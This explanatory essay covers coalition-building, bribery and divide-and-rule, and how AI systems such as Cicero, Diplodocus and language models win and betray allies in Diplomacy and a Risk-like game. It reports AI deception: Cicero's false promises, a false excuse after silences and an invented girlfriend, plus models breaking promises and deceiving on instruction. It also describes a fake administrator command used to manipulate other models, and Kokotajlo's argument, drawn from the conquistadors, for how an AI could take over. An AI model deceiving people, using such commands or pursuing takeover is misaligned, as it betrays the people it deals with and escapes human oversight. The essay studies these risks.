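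Bribes can be even cheaper. Suppose the landowner promises 2.1 to any hunter who chases a hare while the other waits for the stag. If your partner waits for the stag, you now get 5.1 for chasing a hare and 5 for waiting too. If your partner chases a hare, you are better off chasing one too, even without the bribe. So as long as the hunters believe the landowner would pay, both chase hares, nobody qualifies for the bribe, and the landowner pays nothing.

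In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose in every round whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each earns 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and a player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 5. The threat of never cooperating again can keep both cooperating. If they give each round 90% as much weight as the one before it, an outsider has to offer more than 16 to make one of them cheat. If they give it only 60% as much weight, an offer just above 1 is enough. A smaller offer can therefore break an alliance of short-sighted players, which agrees with what Park and Tegmark found about myopia.

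*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, 2004) explains how rulers who rob the whole population can stay in power. In the paper's model, one group has to propose removing the ruler and another has to agree. The ruler threatens to take everything from the group that proposes it and give the proceeds to the group that stays loyal.

Suppose that two groups each earn 10 a year and the ruler takes 5 from each. If the north calls for a revolt, the ruler will seize all of its 10 and give it to the south. The south would then have 20 this year and 5 a year afterwards if it stayed loyal, or 10 every year if it joined the revolt. It does better by staying loyal if it gives each year less than two thirds as much weight as the one before. In that case the north, knowing this, never calls for a revolt, and the ruler keeps taking 5 from each group without ever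 having to pay the south.

If the ruler also had 20 from oil to offer, the south would stay loyal unless it valued each year at least 86% as much as the year before. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier argue that income from natural resources and foreign aid helps such rulers stay in power by letting them buy off opponents. Their cases include Mobutu in Zaire and Trujillo in the Dominican Republic. Invaders have made comparable offers to local allies, and an AI with something valuable to offer could do the same.

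Dividing people may also harm the ruler. In a working paper described on Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Brenton Kenkel modelled a conqueror demanding tribute from a population with any number of groups. He disputed the common belief that a conqueror gains by setting the groups against each other. One drawback is that people busy fighting their neighbours produce less for the conqueror to take. This would discourage a ruler who lives off the population's work, but not one who only needs people to stay out of the way.

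### Making secret deals unsafe

Towns that watch one another can respond when one of them signs a treaty, but not when the deal is secret. *A Disruption Mechanism for Bribes* (2014) proposes making secret partners distrust each other. The state offers amnesty and a bounty to whichever partner first gets the other punished. If the bounty is larger than the bribe, a bribed official gains more by confessing than by staying silent. Anyone who expects this has little reason to offer a bribe. Competition authorities already do something similar when they reduce or cancel the fine of the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess.

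This uses divide and conquer for the public's benefit, and Posner and colleagues also discuss when such tactics make society better off. But people might invent accusations to collect the bounty, and a one-off payment may not be enough for an official who expects years of large favours from the briber.

In *Turning Bribes into Lemons* (2026), Stapenhurst and Clausen looked for the cheapest way to stop a corrupt agreement from forming and arrived at a scheme that resembles poker. The title refers to used cars. A buyer who can't tell which cars are bad ones, or "lemons", has to wonder why the owner is selling, and that suspicion can prevent a sale that would have suited both. The scheme creates the same suspicion by giving the possible conspirators private information, like hands of cards, so that anyone who receives an offer has to wonder what the other person knows.

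Both schemes need an authority that can set rules for the people who might make a deal, and the bounty also needs one that can punish the briber. A national government has this power over its own officials and companies. No authority has such power over governments, so these schemes offer little protection if a state takes the bribe.

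## What did Cicero show about an AI winning human allies?

A Diplomacy player can offer potential allies only promises and the support of a few units, so winning them depends largely on being believed. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that plays full-press Diplomacy and negotiates with people in ordinary English. It had to compete with six people and persuade some of them to help it.

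### Why self-play is not enough

In a game with allies, a strategy can work perfectly among copies of one AI and fail with people. Suppose an AI learns to drive on an island where copies of it drive all the other cars. The copies may all settle on the left side of the road or all on the right, and either prevents crashes. If they settle on the left and the AI then moves to a country where people drive on the right, it will crash, however long it practised. The majority game had the same problem, because A could follow one equilibrium and still lose when B and C followed another.

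Bakhtin and colleagues had found that a self-play program that was superhuman in a two-player version of no-press Diplomacy did poorly in games with several people, because it had learned habits that didn't match what people expected of an ally. Language makes the problem worse. In earlier experiments, AI systems that learned to communicate through self-play did their tasks well in a language that people couldn't understand. More computing power doesn't help, because self-play doesn't teach the AI which conventions people use.

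Meta's researchers therefore started from records of human play. The website webDiplomacy gave them 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included dialogue, with almost 13 million messages in total.

### How Cicero planned its moves

Cicero has a planner, which chooses moves, and a language model, which turns the planned moves into messages. The planner first predicts what the other players will do. It assumes that each player wants a high score but seldom strays far from what people usually do in that position. In symbols, player i tries to maximise

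U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ × D(π_i, τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's strategy, the probability of choosing each possible set of orders, and π_−i is everyone else's strategies. The player's expected score is u_i. A model trained on the human games produces τ_i, its prediction of what a person would do given the board and the messages so far. D measures how far the strategy departs from that prediction, and λ sets the penalty for departing.

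Suppose people in some position make a cautious move 90% of the time and a bold move 10% of the time, and the bold move would earn 5 percentage points more of the total score. Cicero's planner expects the bold move 12% of the time if λ is 0.3, 37% if λ is 0.03, and practically always if λ is 0.001. Cicero used six values from 0.001 to 0.3, which it adjusted to the position. According to Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the aim was to handle both people who would act as their messages implied and people who would do whatever scored best.

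Messages change the plan because they change τ. In one position, Cicero was playing France, at war with England, and offered a truce. Its plan was tested against three replies. When England agreed, the planner estimated an 85% chance that England's fleet would withdraw, and France pulled back too. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, the planner estimated about a 90% chance of an attack, kept France's armies defending the coast and sent the fleet to attack Edinburgh. When England agreed on condition that France also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, France withdrew its fleet but left the armies in place, because moving them would have left it too exposed.

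A false message can easily mislead a model that only imitates people. In another position, such a model gave a 94% chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the model gave Belgium 85%. In human games, people send such thanks after a real agreement, and the model had learned that the two go together but not which causes which. Cicero's planner avoids this mistake because it also checks whether a move is good for the player making it.

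Cicero judged positions using estimates it had learned through self-play, with the same kind of penalty for departing from human habits. Simulating conversations during this training was impractical, so the system learned from records of human games which players' moves tend to go together. Against six programs that coordinated as people do, an agent with these estimates scored 55%, compared with 47% for one whose estimates assumed that everybody acts independently. But an AI that prepares for opponents who may combine can do worse when they don't. Against programs that acted independently, the first agent scored 22% and the second 26%.

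### How it turned plans into messages

The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Meta's researchers trained it on text from the internet and then on the human Diplomacy messages. They also trained it to write messages that fit an "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. For example, if the intent is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write a message requesting that support.

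The human messages weren't labeled with intents, so the researchers inferred them. For each message, a second model predicted what the sender and the recipient would do if the conversation ended there and both confirmed their orders. Lies would have made these predictions less reliable, so the researchers left out the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, which they identified by estimating how likely the other player was to complain the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". In a test on 194 messages, the resulting intents matched what the messages proposed 97% of the time.

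The intent behind each message included the moves Cicero actually planned to make. For the recipient, Cicero chose the plausible move that would help it most, so it tended to propose things the other player had some reason to accept. It replanned every time it sent or received a message.

Cicero filtered out most of its candidate messages. One set of filters, meant to catch nonsense, rejected 53% of the candidates during the games with people. Another rejected messages that didn't fit the intent. A third estimated how each message would affect the recipient's moves, to keep Cicero from, for example, telling a player that it was about to attack them. If eight candidates differed enough in their likely effect, this filter discarded the three worst for Cicero. Some mistakes still got through. In a test game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move.

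Cicero also needed a rule for when to send messages. The top 5% of players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so a system that copied the average would have missed chances to cooperate. The researchers had Cicero try to message every player at the start of each turn in the first two game years, and after that whenever its plan involved working with someone.

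### Forty games against people who didn't know

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know one of the players was a program. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games stopped at the end of the eighth game year, 1908. A solo win scored 100%. Otherwise, players shared the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held. A player with 12 centres, facing others with 8, 6, 4 and 4, would hold 35% of the centres but get 52% of the score.

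Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 130 a game. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

Nine people had a higher average than Cicero. Six of them had played only one game, in which luck counts for a lot, but one averaged 35% over 11 games. Cicero was therefore strong by this league's standards, but not out of human reach as chess engines are. If a share of the score is treated as a chance of winning, the extended Elo formula puts Cicero about 130 points above its average opponent, enough to win about 68% of two-player games. Cicero can't have had more than ten solo wins, since ten would account for nearly all the points it scored, and it probably had far fewer.

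Brown and colleagues also measured how much Cicero's messages helped it cooperate. They compared the orders it gave with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any player had sent a message. They counted the moves in which one player supported another and the supported player actually made the move. Messages raised this count from 2.1 to 2.6 a game, which probably understates their effect because it leaves out goodwill from earlier turns. The human players in the same games managed 3.5. People therefore cooperated more with one another than with Cicero, which suggests that much of its lead came from its tactics.

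### Games in which people knew

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of Cicero's success came from its messages. They ran 24 games with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The players knew beforehand that a computer was taking part. They received at least $70 for a game of about three hours and had ten minutes for each turn. Most games ended after seven game years.

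Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. A Cicero seat won about 20% of the time and a human seat about 6%. Cicero did much better than people with some countries, such as Austria, where it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people with 1.0. With Italy, which needs careful coordination, the averages were almost equal, at 4.1 and 3.9.

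To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each negotiation, and used Cicero's recorded intents as its plans. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient followed it without having planned to. A program translated the messages into moves and compared those moves with the orders. The human players also marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies.

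| | Cicero to people | People to people | People to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Messages that seemed to be lies to the recipient | 14.4% | 7.1% | not measured |
| Messages that the sender marked as lies | not measured | 2.0% | 5.3% |

Both people and Cicero tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people writing to other people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero did. The program that detected persuasion was fairly accurate, so this is probably a real difference. But Cicero's language model is tiny by current standards, so its weakness at persuasion is a poor guide to what AI systems can do now.

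The figures on broken commitments are much less reliable, because about half the cases the program flagged were wrong. Still, nothing suggests that Cicero broke its word more often than people did, although people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. Their suspicions were generally inaccurate, and they correctly spotted only five of the lies other people told them.

People also lied more to Cicero than to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that they did so because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge, and its planner doesn't account for how a message will affect a relationship over the rest of the game. If people think an AI won't remember betrayal, they may be less reliable allies to it than to one another.

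The study concluded that people can reliably identify Cicero. It measured this with the F-score, which is 1 if a player identifies every bot and mistakes no human for one. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But about two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so if the score was for finding bots, a player who labelled all six opponents as Cicero would also have got about 0.81. Players may have become better at telling bots from humans, or just more willing to call everyone a bot.

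### Games among copies

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. Those three wrote ordinary English in 60 games, sent only messages about moves in another 60, and sent random messages from old human games in the last 60.

Playing France, the best position, earned 2.8 more supply centres than playing Russia, the middling one. The best form of messaging, which was restricted to moves, earned 0.2 more centres than random messages. The margin of error ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so this messaging may have made no difference.

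These games between copies of Cicero can't show how messages affect human players. The copies all use the same model of how people play, so each can predict much of what the others will do without any messages. A person may also come to like a friendly neighbour, or resent one who lied, and keep acting on that for years of game time. Cicero's planner has no equivalent beyond what it learned from records of human play.

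The researchers at Meta ran bot games too, and found that the value of talk depends almost entirely on who is listening. One copy of some version of Cicero played against six identical opponents, so an average player would score 14.3%:

| Version of Cicero | Against six programs that imitate people | Against six standard copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
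| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |

The bots that imitated human players were easy to win over. In the human records, players who exchange many friendly messages usually treat each other well, so these bots became friendly to anyone who wrote a lot. The content of the messages hardly mattered, and Cicero scored no worse without its intents or its nonsense filters. Against copies of itself, extra messages made almost no difference, although a copy that neither wrote nor read messages scored about a quarter less. People are probably harder to win over than the imitators and easier than the copies, but the bot games don't show where people fall between the two.

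### Was Cicero honest?

Meta presented honesty as one reason for Cicero's success, and a video on its *AI GAMEPLAY* page describes honesty as a tactic. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Mike Lewis, a member of the team, said Cicero would never intentionally backstab.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the game records in *AI Deception* (2023) and concluded that these claims were false. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they could attack. In another, it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.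 After its computers had been down for ten minutes, it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. By this definition, Cicero can deceive whether or not it has beliefs or intentions of its own. They argue that the North Sea case can't be a change of plan, because Cicero made its promise to England after arranging the attack with Germany.

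Cicero's design suggests another explanation. It matched its messages to the moves it planned for the current turn. To save time in these fast games, it took its moves for later turns from a model of what people usually do instead of planning them. A promise to help England if somebody attacked could therefore sound sincere without any plan behind it. Even an accurate message could become false a minute later if another player's message led Cicero to change its plan, and nothing required it to send a correction.

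Cicero's statements about anything other than moves had even less connection to the truth. The researchers knew the language model made up details about a personal life, so they blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", to prevent this. The list did not stop Cicero from claiming to have a girlfriend.

None of this would have mattered to the person playing England, but it means the two sides were partly talking about different things. The researchers had made Cicero mostly honest about what it was about to do, while Park and colleagues judged everything it told people.

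Cicero could also mislead people by not writing to them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero. He recalled that when Cicero planned to attack or annoy a player, it usually just stopped messaging them, because all the messages it could have sent were honest about the plan and the filter rejected them because they would have hurt Cicero. By the published description, that filter discarded only the worst three of eight candidate messages, so either other filters must have helped or Zijlstra was simplifying.

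On the next turn, Cicero often apologised to the player it had ignored and claimed that it hadn't seen their message in time to change its orders. Zijlstra thought Cicero had presumably learned this excuse from human games, where people often use it after a silence. He said it worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it more than once on the same person. The player often forgave the mistake and kept cooperating, which left Cicero much better off than an honest answer would have.

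This matters more for the question of allies than the open lies do, because nobody designed it. The researchers had built Cicero to avoid false statements about its plans, but its filters and its imitation of human talk together still produced a way to betray people and keep them as allies. It isn't clear how often this happened. Park and colleagues collected examples but did not estimate a rate, and the program that counted broken commitments couldn't detect a silence or a false excuse.

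People also disagree about whether this matters outside the game. A commenter in the forum thread *on the diplomacy ai* compared Cicero to the computer players in the strategy game Civilization, which sometimes attack despite a peace treaty, and thought the deception too far removed from real life to matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites the false promise to England as evidence that AI systems can deceive. The commenter is right that Cicero could only play Diplomacy, but its excuse worked because people tend to forgive a plausible mistake, and they do that outside games too. The same technology may also help people who are being deceived. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to identify proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

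### Recruiting allies in a short game between equals

Meta's researchers kept Cicero's identity secret partly because they expected people to treat a known AI differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, some players said they had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it, though they often couldn't. Leader-bashing usually starts when a player gets ahead, but a known AI might face an alliance from the first turn. The 24 later games are weak evidence against this, because Cicero usually held at least four of the seven seats, so the two or three people in a typical game could not have outnumbered it.

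The short games probably helped Cicero in other ways. A league game took less than two hours, and the players couldn't see each other's usernames, so nobody could warn the next opponents about an ally who went quiet before attacking. In such a game, an excuse only has to work once on each person, which isn't enough in a relationship that lasts for years. But longer games might suit an AI that, unlike Cicero, could plan how to build trust over time.

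Fast turns also favour a player who can hold several conversations at once. Cicero used a separate machine for its conversation with each of the other six players, while a person had to divide five minutes among all of them. In the 24 games with ten-minute turns, each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages on average, and each person about 107. Longer turns would reduce this advantage in a board game, but an AI negotiating with thousands of people at once would have a much larger advantage.

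Cicero also started each game about as strong as everybody else. It had three or four units, so it could offer a neighbour useful support from the first turn. In a handicap game it would have fewer units to lend, and an AI that started with none would have to rely on persuasion, which Cicero did worse than people. Equal strength also made it an ordinary partner. The people it played were already competing with one another, so a person who joined Cicero against England gave up no more than they would have by joining France.

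## How have other AI systems done in games with several players?

Cicero had good tactics and could also talk, so its results reflect both. Other AI systems have played games in which players can't exchange messages or in which forming a partnership is cheating. In newer experiments, language models negotiate with people or with one another. Comparing these games helps show how much an AI can win by skill alone when several people are playing.

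### Six-player poker

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm reported in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that their program Pluribus was stronger than top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. Pluribus learned by self-play, starting from random moves and without records of human games. Training took eight days on a single server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. During a hand, Pluribus also searched for better moves, allowing for opponents who might start to fold, call or raise more often, but it didn't adapt to the habits of the people at the table.

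Since an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing with more than two players, Brown and Sandholm set themselves the goal of beating strong people in practice.

In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over twelve days, each time against five professionals from a pool of thirteen. All of them had won more than $1 million at poker, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study Pluribus's habits. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). Facebook AI (2019), which worked with Brown and Sandholm on the program, put this at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar, and said it was more than professionals usually expect to win against a mix of professionals and amateurs. But the standard error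 was 0.025 big blinds, so the true advantage could be anything from almost nothing to about twice the estimate.

In another test, the professionals Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias separately played 5,000 hands each against five copies of Pluribus. They lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Facebook AI later added results for Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker. He lost 5 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 10, so he may have been as good as the program.

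The five copies of Pluribus could not gang up on the human, because Pluribus doesn't know who its opponents are. The five professionals couldn't properly gang up on Pluribus either, because collusion is cheating in poker. Facebook AI noted that the game also gives players little opportunity to communicate and collude, so the same approach might fail in other settings. Five professionals who showed one another their cards and shared their winnings would have been a much harder test. Pluribus's results are good evidence that a skilled AI can beat many people who each play for themselves, but almost no evidence about coalitions.

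The result is seven years old, and human players have improved since. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown said that all professional poker players now train with bots.

### Diplomacy without messages

Self-play from scratch was enough for poker, but it failed in the full game of Diplomacy. Meta's self-play program DORA had been superhuman in the two-player version. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tournament of the full game that included DORA and three programs that had learned from human play.

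The tournament had 200 games without messages, each with one program and six people. The people were drawn from 62 participants who ranged from beginners to experts. The scoring was the same as in Cicero's league, so an average player would get 14.3%. Each game ended at a random point, usually between the game years 1909 and 1913, so nobody knew which turn would be the last.

| Program | How it learned | Average score over 50 games | Rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
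|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a strong pull towards human habits | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Training against programs that imitate people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

Like Cicero's planner, Diplodocus penalizes departures from what people usually do. It assumes that some opponents stick closely to human habits while others mostly play for the best score, and it mostly plays for the best score itself.

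The two Diplodocus programs' averages had standard errors of 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people. One person averaged 25% over 13 games and another averaged 22% over 57. Under the extended Elo formula, Diplodocus-High's average of 27% puts it about 140 points above its average opponent, while Cicero's lead, in games with messages, was about 130. The comparison is rough because the two programs faced different people, but it fits the other evidence that much of Cicero's success came from its tactics.

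DORA shows that a program that is superhuman at two-player Diplomacy may play poorly in the seven-player game. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed its games without knowing which program they were looking at. They thought it picked fights it couldn't win alone, attacked too many players at once and didn't expect people to hold a grudge. One wrote that they would love to play in a game with DORA because their own chance of a solo win would rise dramatically. The strongest player in a truel loses because the others aim at it, but DORA lost largely because it gave the others reasons to attack it and little reason to help.

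All three experts picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They agreed on little else. For example, one called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. The expert who praised it wanted it as an ally partly because its reasons for changing sides were predictable, and a person might be able to exploit that predictability.

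The people in the tournament knew that one of the seven players was a program, but not which one. Bakhtin and colleagues kept everyone anonymous partly so that people wouldn't team up to eliminate it. Diplodocus therefore achieved its 27% while hidden, and it might have done much worse if the other players had known which one it was.

### How Diplodocus won and used friends

Markus Zijlstra, the expert who described Cicero's silences, also played against Diplodocus. In one game that Dharna and colleagues report, he was Austria and Diplodocus was Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players of the silent game often take as a declaration of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support units of his that were in no danger. Zijlstra read this as an offer to work together. When he accepted and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus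 immediately launched what he called a crippling attack.

It isn't clear that Diplodocus planned this betrayal. Its search looks only one turn ahead, and one of the three experts thought that Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn. Supporting Austria may have looked best on one turn and attacking Austria on the next. But Zijlstra was worse off whether or not the betrayal was planned, and Diplodocus gained his trust without language.

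Diplodocus also got away with openings that looked harmless to the players who could have punished them. As Germany, it often built fleets instead of armies and went north to Scandinavia, which left its western border weak. Most French players passed up the chance to attack because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them. This is what Walt's theory of threats would predict.

Its choice of allies was also unusually bold. Zijlstra said that experienced players learn to hang back at first, see who seems friendly and then join that person. Diplodocus committed to one alliance from the start, which was risky but made a strong case for the alliance. Zijlstra suspected that he and other experts could raise their average scores by copying it, but he hated the idea of throwing away a game he might have done well in. One of the reviewers saw the drawback in Diplodocus-High, which often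 kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it. A strategy like this suits a program that plays hundreds of games for the best average much better than it suits a player who must not lose even once.

### Language models against one another

Cicero and Diplodocus were built only for Diplomacy. In August 2025, Duffy, Paech and colleagues tested general-purpose language models at the full game, including messages, without special training (*Democratizing Diplomacy*). The tested model always played France, and copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral, played the other six powers. Each tested model played 20 games, which ended by game year 1925 at the latest.

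Models scored one point for each year they survived and each supply centre they held at the end, plus a bonus for winning early. A model that lasted until 1925 without winning and held 16 centres would score 41. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 came second with 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4. The margins of error were around 3 points for the leaders, so their order could be due to chance, but larger models generally did better.

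The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. Devstral-Small often left its units still, but after Duffy and colleagues told it in very strong terms to attack, it won nine in ten games as France, up from three in ten.

After every round of messages, each model rated the other powers on a scale from enemy to ally. Models with more supply centres gave the others lower ratings, and dominant models came to rate all of them as enemies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was the only exception. These low ratings may be accurate, since only one player can win and everyone else has a reason to stop the leader. The other powers also usually rated a player lower as it grew, which is what early leader-bashing would look like.

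But a low rating doesn't hurt the leader unless the other players act on it together. o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even when it had a large army, while Kimi-K2 was much less popular and scored almost as well. The six small models may have been hostile to Kimi-K2 but failed to combine against it.

Duffy and colleagues also compared the two leaders in games without messages, where o3's advantage grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. They suggest that o3's reluctance to take territory from allies had held it back. That is plausible, but with so few games the change could also be luck.

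### Broken promises and false commands

To measure honesty, Duffy and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the promises that four models made in eight games each and check them against the models' later orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google, broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. The models mostly kept promises to stay neutral, which required little of them, but broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support another player's units or join an attack.

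Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. The models had particular trouble with support orders, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of all their orders as invalid. GPT-4o also counted a failure to act as a broken promise. These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.8%, which was a share of all its messages rather than its promises.

In another experiment by Duffy and colleagues, Turkey started with four supply centres, and all six other powers considered it an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of messages to improve its relations with the other powers, which were all played by Mistral-Small. The researchers told the model which method to use and ran 20 trials of each. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness.

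One method was to send a message disguised as a compulsory command from an administrator. It worked in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lies, and moved the ratings more than twice as far as the best honest or dishonest argument. So an isolated party can sometimes break up an alliance of AI systems by attacking the systems themselves, without offering anything. The experiment measured only what the six powers said about Turkey, not whether they stopped attacking it, and Mistral-Small is a weak model. Stronger models have since overtaken all those that Duffy and colleagues tested.

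### How people and models negotiate

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (December 2025) compared the messages that humans and language models send. They used a language model to label messages from human games on webDiplomacy with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and paying compliments. The model's labels matched those of experts moderately well, and better than those of paid crowd workers did.

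People who used any of the eight tactics more tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20). Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres. But even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 6% of the variation in results, and success may lead to more use of the tactics, since a player who is doing well has more to offer and more reason to talk.

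Li and colleagues then gave language models situations from the same games and asked them to write the messages. The models used a different mix of tactics from people, and training them on human messages brought them closer to the human mix. This shows that a model's negotiating style is easy to change, but not which style wins more allies, because a message can sound human and still persuade no one.

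### One person against three models

A newer experiment did measure who won. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a four-player game based on the board game Risk. The players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of capturing two particular regions. The first to succeed wins. Players can see only the territories they hold or border. Once a turn, a player may open a private negotiation of up to eight messages, though nothing enforces the deals. Players may also send troops to strengthen somebody else's territory.

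Forty students and staff at a university played 82 games, each against three language models. The researchers then had models play from the same 82 starting positions without people. They used six models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and some small, cheap ones.

| | People | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
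| Promises of support to the other player, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations in which the player sent a deceptive message | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

Four equal players would each win a quarter of the games. People won much more often than that, and about as often as the best model, although the margin of error on their win rate is about 11 percentage points either way. The three models in each game could have combined against the one person but evidently didn't do so effectively. The models negotiated generously, often promising troops to a rival, which people almost never did. O'Neill and colleagues note a tension between training a model to be a helpful assistant and asking it to compete.

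The study also overstates its evidence when it describes people as significantly less reliable partners than the models. The gap between people and the average model could easily be due to chance, and only the gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly larger than chance would likely produce.

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than any other player, but researchers who read its private reasoning found that it sent deceptive messages in almost a third of its negotiations. A player can mislead others about its goals and still honor its agreements, and this may be a better way to keep allies than breaking promises.

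O'Neill and colleagues then changed the instructions for one model at a time, in games with no people. They used 162 starting positions, from which a model with normal instructions won 22.2% of the time:

| Change to one player | Games won |
|---|---|
| It cannot negotiate | 12.3% |
| It deals with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| It negotiates more aggressively | 30.9% |
| It asks for more support | 30.9% |
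| It deceives when necessary | 32.7% |

A player's wins fell by almost half when it lost the ability to negotiate, so allies matter a lot in this game. Being free to change partners also seems to help. The gains from the last three changes would shrink if every player made them, since only one can win. But a short instruction to deceive raised a model's win rate by almost half, so how models behave with ordinary instructions is a poor guide to what they could do if they tried harder to win. Stronger models have come out since this experiment.

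## How did small Spanish forces conquer Mexico and Peru?

The AI systems that played poker and Diplomacy began each game about as strong as their opponents. By contrast, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 men to face an empire of several million people, and two years later he held its capital. Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of Peru in 1532 with 168 men. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used these cases to argue that an AI could take over the world while starting with almost none of the world's resources.

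### Kokotajlo's argument

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues against a view that Kokotajlo had heard from several people, including the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. As he summarises it, one party can take over the world only if it has more power than everybody else combined, so it must either start out large, like the United States or China, or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while. On this view, a single AI project is unlikely to grow that much faster, because rapid progress would probably happen in many places at once.

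Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors were counterexamples. His third case was Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque each had a tiny fraction of the local power, learned much of what they needed on the way, and spent part of their campaigns fighting other Europeans. Cortés was acting against orders, and he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him.

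The Spaniards had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo asked whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He doubted it, and guessed that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spaniards had gained from earlier conquests. An AI might get the same advantage from intelligence instead of experience.

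In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described a military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey the conqueror. The conqueror beats one rival, recruits that rival's followers and uses them against the next, so he never has to be stronger than everybody at once. Kokotajlo suggested that a conflict over AI might set people with AI advisers against people without them. The first group would win, but by the end the advisers would be the real rulers, using the people who obeyed them to put down those who didn't.

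Kokotajlo admitted that he was not a historian, that he had relied on encyclopedia articles and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. Historians also describe the Spaniards' allies as important, but they give those allies a much larger role in the outcome than he does.

### Mexico: a coalition against Tenochtitlan

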